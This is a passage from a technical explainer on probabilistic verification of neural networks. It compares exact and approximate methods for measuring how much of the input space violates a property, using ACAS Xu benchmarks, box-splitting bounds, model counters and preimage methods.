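$$\mathrm{Vol} = \frac{1}{n!}\,\bigl|\det(v_1 - v_0,\; \dots,\; v_n - v_0)\bigr|.$$

For the example network's triangle, the determinant is 1/2 × 1/2 and n! is 2, so its area is 1/8. The violating set of the five-input version is also a simplex, with volume (1/2)⁵/120 = 1/3,840.

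To compute the volume of a polytope that is not a simplex, a program splits it into simplices and adds up their volumes. The number of simplices grows quickly with the number of inputs. For n inputs, the standard split of a box uses n! simplices, which is 120 for five inputs and about 3.6 million for ten.

For networks with more inputs, programs estimate the volume by random sampling. In two dimensions, this means placing a circle inside the polytope, measuring what share of random points from the polytope lands in it, and dividing the circle's area by that share. The largest circle that fits in the example network's triangle has an area of 0.0674, and about 53.9% of random points in the triangle land in it, so the triangle's area is about 0.0674/0.539 = 0.125.

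In many dimensions, the ball would be too small for random points to hit. Ge describes the usual remedy, which is to stretch the polytope into a rounder shape and then place a series of growing balls around its centre. Each ball cuts out a part of the polytope with at most twice the volume of the part before, so at least half of the points drawn from one part fall in the next smaller one. The volume of the whole polytope is the volume of the smallest ball, which a formula gives, multiplied by the ratios between successive parts. This takes about 17 stages for five inputs and about 765 for a hundred.

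The points come from a random walk. Each step picks an input axis at random and moves the current point along that direction to a random position inside the polytope. In theory, the walk needs a number of steps proportional to n² or n³ before the points are close to uniform. Ge cites numerical studies in which n steps were enough for polytopes with dozens of dimensions, and practical tools use this shorter walk.

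The available solvers differ in what they return and how many inputs they can handle:

| Tool or method | Result for linear constraints | Size |
|---|---|---|
| LattE and its successor Barvinok | exact number of whole-number points | Barvinok often struggles above 10 variables |
| Ge's random-walk counter | approximate number of whole-number points | up to 80 dimensions |
| Best volume estimators | approximate volume | around 100 dimensions |

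VolCE (Ge et al., 2018) takes linear constraints joined by "and" and "or" and computes either the volume of the solution set or the number of integer solutions. To count grid points instead of measuring volume, an engineer can keep the same list of polytopes, measure lengths in grid steps, and run LattE on each polytope.

These sizes apply to a single polytope. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, few enough for any of the tools, but it can have a huge number of regions. The 50 units of one layer can cut a five-dimensional piece into at most about 2.4 million smaller ones, so six layers allow up to about 10³⁸ regions. Exact methods can be slow even on small networks, such as the VCAS family, which is designed to avoid collisions by climbing or descending. In tests by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method by Matoba and Fleuret took 6,352 seconds on average to describe the VCAS inputs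 that lead to one chosen advisory, and the answer consisted of 131 polytopes.

### Bounds from boxes

The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths. To approximate the violating share of the input volume, a program only has to sort boxes into wholly violating, wholly safe and undecided ones. The combined share of the violating boxes is a lower bound, and adding the undecided boxes gives an upper bound.

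For the example network, suppose each round cuts every undecided box into four by halving its range in both inputs. A box is violating if its upper right corner satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1/2, and safe if its lower left corner satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1/2. Some safe boxes touch the triangle at one corner, but a single point has no area.

| Round | Side of the smallest boxes | Undecided area | Bounds on the volume share | Boxes tested so far |
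|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 25% | 0% to 25% | 5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 12.5% | 6.25% to 18.75% | 9 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 6.25% | 9.38% to 15.63% | 17 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 3.13% | 10.94% to 14.06% | 33 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 0.78% | 12.11% to 12.89% | 129 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.05% | 12.48% to 12.52% | 2,049 |

The undecided area halves in every round, so the bounds never meet, but 129 boxes are enough to bring them within one percentage point of each other.

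In this table, narrowing the gap tenfold takes about ten times as many boxes. With n inputs it takes about 10ⁿ⁻¹ times as many, the same growth as for splitting on a grid, so five inputs need about 10,000 times as many. This box method therefore finds a rough interval quickly but takes very long to find a precise one.

### Bounding the output on a box

For the example network, interval propagation finds the exact range of outputs on each box. In networks with more units, the ranges are usually too wide. Take a network that computes

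$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2).$$

Its output is always 0 on the unit square. Interval propagation treats the three terms as unrelated, so it gives a range from −2s to 2s on a box with side s.

Linear relaxation, which stores the bounds as formulas in the inputs, does better. Here every unit is on, the formulas cancel, and the range is exactly 0. If a unit's input z can lie on either side of zero, from ℓ < 0 to u > 0, its output is not a linear function of z, and the program encloses it between two straight lines:

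$$\frac{u}{u-\ell}\,z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-\ell}\,(z - \ell).$$

ProVe_SLR, the graphics-card counter by Marzari and colleagues whose running times appeared in the section on exact counts, uses these lines. SLR stands for symbolic linear relaxation. On their desktop computer, the program ran short of memory and wrote partial results to disk, which they give as a main cause of its long running times.

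### ProbabilityBounds

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) build the box method into an algorithm called ProbabilityBounds, which bounds the probability that a condition g ≥ 0 holds for a random input. If inputs are uniformly distributed and g is at least 0 exactly on the violating inputs, this probability is the volume share. For the example network, g is the output y.

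The algorithm starts with the whole region as a single box, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. It then repeats five steps:

1. It selects a batch of undecided boxes, taking the most probable ones first. With uniform inputs, these are the largest.
2. It computes a lower and an upper bound on g for every box in the batch, using a linear relaxation method called CROWN.
3. If the lower bound on g is at least 0, it adds the box's probability to the lower bound on the share. If the upper bound on g is below 0, it subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound on the share. Either way, it discards the box.
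4. It reports the current bounds.
5. It splits the remaining boxes of the batch in two along one input and puts the halves back on the list.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the reported bounds are correct after every step, as long as the method for bounding g is correct. This holds because the algorithm counts a box as violating or safe only once the bounds on g prove that it is, and the boxes don't overlap. An engineer can therefore stop the algorithm after any step and still have a valid interval.

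Their second result says that the two bounds converge to the true probability. It needs four conditions:

- The range that the method computes for g shrinks to zero as the box shrinks to a point. Interval propagation and CROWN both have this property.
- The splitting rule eventually shortens every side of every box.
- The selection rule eventually reaches every box with a positive probability.
- The inputs with g exactly equal to 0 have a total probability of zero.

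The network that always outputs 0 shows why the last condition matters. If y ≥ 0 is the violation, every input violates, so the true share is 100%. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of −2s on every box, which approaches 0 as the boxes shrink but never reaches it. No box is ever settled, and the bounds on the share stay at 0% and 100%. CROWN would settle this network in exact arithmetic, but a rounding error that puts the computed bound even a billionth below zero would leave the boxes undecided.

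Boetius and colleagues call the condition only mildly restrictive, because one can replace g ≥ 0 with g ≥ ε for a tiny positive ε. This restores convergence, but for the network that always outputs 0, it changes the answer from 100% to 0%. Anyone who makes this replacement should run it with both ε and −ε, and report both results if they differ.

The convergence theorem also doesn't cover the splitting rule in the experiments. Boetius and colleagues chose which input to split with BaBSB, a rule that estimates which split would improve the bounds on g most. The theorem does cover a variant that splits the longest side at regular intervals, and they found that this variant performs about as well. The bounds are correct with any splitting rule.

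Rounding is a more general gap. Boetius and colleagues describe their bounds as certain, but they say that a practical program must allow for floating-point errors when it adds up the boxes' probabilities, and that they don't address this. A program could do so by rounding every addition to the lower bound down and every subtraction from the upper bound up. Rounding inside the deployed network would still need the separate check from the section on floating-point inputs.

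### Integer and categorical inputs

ProbabilityBounds halves a continuous input at its midpoint. For an integer input, it also rounds the two new edges to whole numbers, so an age from 18 to 65, with its midpoint at 41.5, splits into 18 to 41 and 42 to 65. If the midpoint is a whole number, the program has to assign it to only one half, or it would count that number's probability twice.

A network usually takes a categorical variable as several inputs, one per category, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. The algorithm splits such a group into "this category" and "any other category". After enough splits, one box has a 0 for every category. No real input has this form, so the box has probability zero and the algorithm drops it.

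If all inputs are discrete and bounded, every box shrinks to a single input after finitely many splits, and both bounds then equal the exact share. For a mix of discrete and continuous inputs, the algorithm computes the weighted sum described in the section on mixed inputs, taking the weights from the input distribution. That distribution need not be uniform, but the program must be able to calculate the probability of a box directly.

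Boetius and colleagues compared this approach with plain enumeration on networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They checked whether the predictions treat men and women similarly enough. Enumeration was faster with up to three input variables. Their tool solved each problem with up to seven variables in less than 30 minutes, but it didn't finish the one with eight, which has 2.4 billion possible inputs, within an hour. At the 2.24 million runs per second given in the section on exact counts, running the network on all 2.4 billion inputs would take about 18 minutes, plus the time to look up each input's probability. The result of such a comparison depends a lot on how well the enumeration is programmed.

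### Results on ACAS Xu

Boetius and colleagues tested ProbabilityBounds on property φ₂ and the three ACAS Xu networks for which Marzari and colleagues had published rates from ProVe_SLR. They also ran ε-ProVe, the algorithm from the paper on enumerating safe regions. It also splits the region into boxes, but it estimates each box's output range from random samples, so its bounds hold only with a chosen probability.

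| | Network 4.3 | Network 4.9 | Network 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbabilityBounds, 10 seconds | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.90% to 4.13% |
| ProbabilityBounds, 1 minute | 0.61% to 2.26% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 1.55% to 3.10% |
| ProbabilityBounds, 1 hour | 1.12% to 1.75% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 1.97% to 2.57% |
| ProVe_SLR | 1.43% in 8 h 46 min | 0.15% in 12 h 21 min | 2.20% in 4 h 35 min |
| ε-ProVe, upper bound with 99.9% confidence | 3.61% in 65 s | 0.73% in 20 s | 4.52% in 57 s |

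All three ProVe_SLR rates lie inside the one-hour intervals from ProbabilityBounds, so the results of the two independent programs agree. ProVe_SLR had better hardware, since its times come from Marzari and colleagues' computer with a modern graphics card, while ProbabilityBounds used only the processor of an older desktop. But ProbabilityBounds gave less precise results, and an interval 0.6 points wide is much easier to compute than a rate with two decimals.

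ProbabilityBounds had mixed results against ε-ProVe. On networks 4.3 and 5.8, it had a tighter upper bound after ten seconds than ε-ProVe had after about a minute, and its bound doesn't depend on chance. On network 4.9, ε-ProVe reached an upper bound of 0.73% in 20 seconds, while ProbabilityBounds was still at 1.55% after a minute. ProbabilityBounds was both tighter and faster in 13 of the 36 cases that Boetius and colleagues compared.

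Network 4.9 also shows a weakness of the box method when violations are rare. After a minute, the lower bound was still 0.00%, so the interval didn't establish that the network violates the property, which an ordinary verifier can do by finding one counterexample. After an hour, the upper bound was still more than three times the lower bound.

The interval widths fit the estimate that, with five inputs, making the interval ten times narrower takes about 10,000 times as much work. On network 4.3, the interval shrank by a factor of 2.6 between one minute and one hour, which should have taken about 47 times the work by that estimate and actually took 60 times as long. At the same rate, narrowing the interval to 0.01 points would take the desktop computer more than a thousand years. A graphics card could hardly make up the whole difference, which is another reason to read the "exact" rates of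 ProVe_SLR as volume shares with a small undecided remainder.

Boetius and colleagues also compared ProbabilityBounds, which divides the input space into boxes, with SpaceScanner, a program that Converse and colleagues published in 2020, which divides it into polytopes. Converse and colleagues reported an average of 33 minutes per problem for a task on one ACAS Xu network, in which only two of the five inputs vary, each by at most 5% of its range. ProbabilityBounds averaged 21 seconds on 125 problems of the same kind, on weaker hardware. The reference inputs were different, because the training data isn't public and Boetius and colleagues drew theirs at random. They say they stayed with boxes because splitting on the states of ReLU units, as the fastest yes/no verifiers do, creates pieces whose probability takes a lot of computation to find.

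### What pact counts

Some solvers accept formulas that mix discrete and continuous variables and return a number that can be mistaken for a volume. One of them is pact, which Shaw and Meel (2025) present in *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains*. It counts the assignments to the discrete variables for which at least one choice of the continuous variables satisfies the formula.

Suppose that x₁ in the example network is any number from 0 to 1 and x₂ is a bit. Every x₁ up to 1/2 violates the property when x₂ = 0, and none does when x₂ = 1. The count that pact estimates is therefore 1, the number of bit values with a violation. If the threshold changed so that only x₁ up to 0.0001 violated the property, the count would still be 1, but the violating share of the volume for x₂ = 0 would fall from 50% to 0.01%. Shaw and Meel name weighted model integration as the related problem of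 computing a volume.

If the discrete variables were the on/off states of the ReLU units, the same definition would give the number of activation patterns with a violating input, which is also the number of polytopes the exact procedure would have to measure. This number is 1 for the example network and 3 for the strip network, including the line without area.

Like the algorithm by Chistikov and colleagues, pact uses random constraints to divide the solutions into cells of roughly equal size. It lists the solutions in one small cell, blocking the discrete part of each one so that it is counted only once, and multiplies the count by the number of cells. With the settings used in the experiments, the result has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. On 64 formulas with a known count, the best version was off by 3% on average and by 26% at most. It finished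 456 of 3,119 test formulas within an hour each, while the earlier tool by Chistikov and colleagues finished 83. The formulas came from a general collection for SMT solvers, so these results are weak evidence of its speed on neural networks.

### Preimage bounds

Other researchers call the violating set a preimage, meaning all inputs in a region that a network maps to a given set of outputs. Work on preimage bounds aims for a list of simple shapes that shows where those inputs are, with the volume as a by-product. Marzari and colleagues (2025) try to keep this list short so that people can read it.

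Their method, RF-ProVe, trains a collection of small decision trees on 20,000 random inputs, labelled by running the network. Each tree cuts the region into boxes, and the boxes in which all the training inputs violate the property become candidates. For a candidate with too few training inputs, the method draws fresh ones and keeps the box only if all of them violate the property. The number required is

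$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}.$$

With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, the sample is 1,379 random inputs per box. If less than 99.5% of a box were violating, the chance that all the sampled inputs violate the property would be below 0.1%. This confidence applies to each box separately, so the confidence that every box in a list is at least 99.5% violating is lower.

On DubinsRejoin, a control task from aerospace research, the goal was to cover 90% of the preimage:

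| Method | Guarantee for the shapes | Number of shapes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | certain | 1,002 | 78.7% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | statistical | 4,929 | 85.0% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | statistical | 136 | 90.1% | 66 s |

About 0.3% of the volume that RF-ProVe returned was safe. RF-ProVe wasn't always the fastest method. On the Lunar Lander task it took 59 seconds and ε-ProVe took 12, though ε-ProVe returned ten times as many boxes.

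The coverage figures are estimates from 10,000 random inputs. Marzari and colleagues prove a guarantee for coverage, but it assumes that the preimage is a finite set of boxes, and the example network's triangle is not. The proof also requires far more training inputs than the experiments used. For a network with four inputs and trees of the depth they chose, it would need more than 1.4 billion.

The boxes in RF-ProVe's list can also overlap, so adding up their volumes can overstate the unsafe share of the input volume. The list is more useful for finding and explaining unsafe regions than for measuring them. PREMAP's shapes don't overlap and contain only inputs from the preimage, so their total volume is a valid lower bound on the preimage's volume.

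### Converting a volume into a count and back

Let v be the volume share of a property's region B, and place one grid point in every cell of side δ, at the same random position in each. The expected number of violating points is then exactly

$$\text{expected grid count} = v \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Vol}(B)}{\delta^{\,n}}.$$

For network 4.3, the one-hour interval of 1.12% to 1.75% corresponds to about 2.2 to 3.5 billion points on a grid with step 0.001 over the φ₂ region. This interval applies to the average count over all positions of the grid. The count on a particular grid can differ from this average by the boundary error described in the section on grid steps. For the example network and a step of 0.1, the formula gives 12.5 points, but the fixed grid contains 21.

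For the same reason, bounds on the violating share of the volume don't bound the violating share of grid points. After the third round of splitting, the example network's violating share of the volume lies between 9.38% and 15.63%, but its violating share of points on the grid with step 0.1 is 17.4%.

The saved boxes also give guaranteed bounds on the grid count. Every grid point in a violating box violates the property, and only points in undecided boxes are uncertain, if points on shared edges are assigned to the undecided boxes. After the third round, 13 of the 121 grid points lie in violating boxes and 10 in undecided ones, so the grid count is between 13 and 23. This method works for any grid and needs no assumption about the boundary.

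The reverse conversion multiplies the count by δⁿ and divides by the volume of B. It is safe under these conditions:

- The grid is evenly spaced, or the count weights each point by the gaps around it, as float32 inputs require.
- The boundary error is small compared with the violating volume. Shifting the grid at random several times shows whether it is.
- Both figures refer to the same region and to the same version of the network, either the real-valued model or the deployed program.

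When the violating set is small, the second condition is the first to fail. In the version of the example network with the constant 0.99, violating inputs fill 0.005% of the volume, so the expected number of violating points on the grid with step 0.1 is 0.005. The grid contains one, which gives a share of 1%, 200 times too high. When the expected count is below about 1, the grid count depends almost entirely on where the points happen to lie, and only a finer grid or a direct volume calculation gives a usable share.
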